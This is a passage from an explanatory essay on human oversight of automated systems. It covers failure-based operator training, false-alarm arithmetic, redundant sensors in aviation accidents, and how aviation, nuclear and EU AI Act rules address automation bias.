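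How long the effect lasts is less clear. In Reichenbach and colleagues' two-hour sessions, students who had seen an early failure kept checking more, although their trust partly recovered. Drivers in the simulator study *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) returned to normal faster. Their trust fell after an automation failure but then recovered fully, and they stopped the extra monitoring as soon as the failure ended. Operators would probably need repeated exposure to failures. Airport security offers a model, in which software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then tells the screener that the image was a test.

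Showing operators too many failures in training could cause the opposite problem. In the earlier example of checking a reliable controller, the best interval was ten hours, at a total cost of 10 an hour. An operator who believed that failures were 100 times as common would check every hour, at a total cost of about 50 an hour. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling operators how rare real failures are and that training deliberately includes more of them.

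### Practising surprises

Operators may handle a failure well in training because they know it is coming. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came as they usually did in training, but less appropriately and with wide variation when they came unexpectedly. The pilots had much less practice at recognising when a response was needed than at carrying it out.

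Varied practice seems to help. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) had two small groups of pilots practise handling problems in a simulator, one with predictable training and the other with varied, unpredictable training. The second group did better in a later test with an unfamiliar surprise. That test was closer to an unanticipated event than the tests in most training research, but with so few pilots the size of the benefit is uncertain.

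Since March 2019, US airlines have also had to give pilots simulator practice in hand flying with unreliable airspeed and in recovering from a full stall. Both would have been useful to the crew of Air France 447. But a pilot who expects these exercises at every training session may learn them as routines.

Operators also need practice without their usual display. Losing a graphical display may have slowed the Delft students who had trained with one, and Youmans and Ohlsson found that practised people adapted poorly to a backup instrument. An instructor could blank a screen or make one gauge drift without announcing it, then ask operators what they believe the system is doing and how sure they are. This exercise would reveal overconfidence as well as poor performance. It would also leave less simulator time for known emergencies, so a plant would have to decide how much time to spend preparing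 for unknown ones.

### Making failures obvious

Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously sounds easy to follow, but an alarm for rare failures will mostly be false. Suppose that a controller fails in one hour out of every 10,000. An alarm detects 99% of failures and sounds falsely in 1% of normal hours. When it sounds, the probability that the controller has really failed is

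(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

An operator would soon learn to ignore such an alarm, as many ships' officers have. If the alarm sounds only when two such detectors agree, and their errors are independent, the probability that an alarm signals a real failure rises to about 50%. The pair would miss about 2% of failures instead of 1%, but that seems a small drawback for an alarm that operators will believe.

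The calculation assumes independence, which the position alarm on the Royal Majesty lacked. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing revised MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors instead of relying on one. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew.

When two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong. With three, a computer can go with the majority, but the majority may be wrong if its sensors share a fault. In 2008, water froze in two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 near Perpignan, France, and held them at nearly the same angle. The flight control computers rejected the third sensor, which was working. The crew lost control during a low-speed test, and all seven people on board died. A different kind of instrument, or a physical check such as a mass balance, is less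 likely to fail in the same way.

Even an obvious failure can leave the operator with too much to work out, as when the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447. Graphs of recent readings could help by showing what changed first, or by revealing a problem before the automation disconnects. There is little direct evidence of how much they help. The nuclear trial by Lau and colleagues included a display with small trend plots, but that display differed from the others in several ways, so the trial could not isolate the plots' effect.

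### What the rules require

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and AI all ask designers to consider human error, but none of the rules below requires testing whether a display makes operators overconfident.

The US airworthiness rule 14 CFR 25.1302 took effect in July 2013 and covers cockpit equipment on large aircraft. It requires clear information, and equipment must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way wherever its behaviour matters to pilots. Designers must also, as far as practicable, give pilots a way to manage errors that can be "reasonably expected in service". The rule is a sensible standard for confusing modes, but it is written for trained pilots and foreseeable errors, so it offers less protection in situations nobody foresaw. A manufacturer updating an older model does not always have to meet the newest rules in full.

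NRC staff use two non-binding guides when they review designs for US nuclear plants. NUREG-0700, revised in 2020, gives detailed criteria for displays. For example, a failed sensor should produce a distinct change on the screen. NUREG-0711, revised in 2012, covers the design process and calls for testing the complete control room with crews in a realistic simulator.

That test comes closer than the aviation rule to what the evidence supports. Its scenarios should include failed instruments and displays, tasks that procedures do not fully cover, and some accidents more severe than those the plant was designed to withstand. However, designers choose those accidents using the plant's risk analysis, so events missing from the analysis may be missing from the test too. Crews can also pass by controlling the plant well, even if nobody asks how sure they were of their diagnosis.

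Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since explaining the bias to students in Skitka's study reduced only one of the two kinds of error it causes. Article 14 does not specify what share of wrong outputs an overseer should catch, or require designers to measure the share overseers do catch by mixing known errors into realistic work.

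For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks could help if the two people make different mistakes, but they may well make the same mistake if both see the same persuasive but wrong match. In Skitka's study, pairs caught no more errors than people working alone.

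Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.
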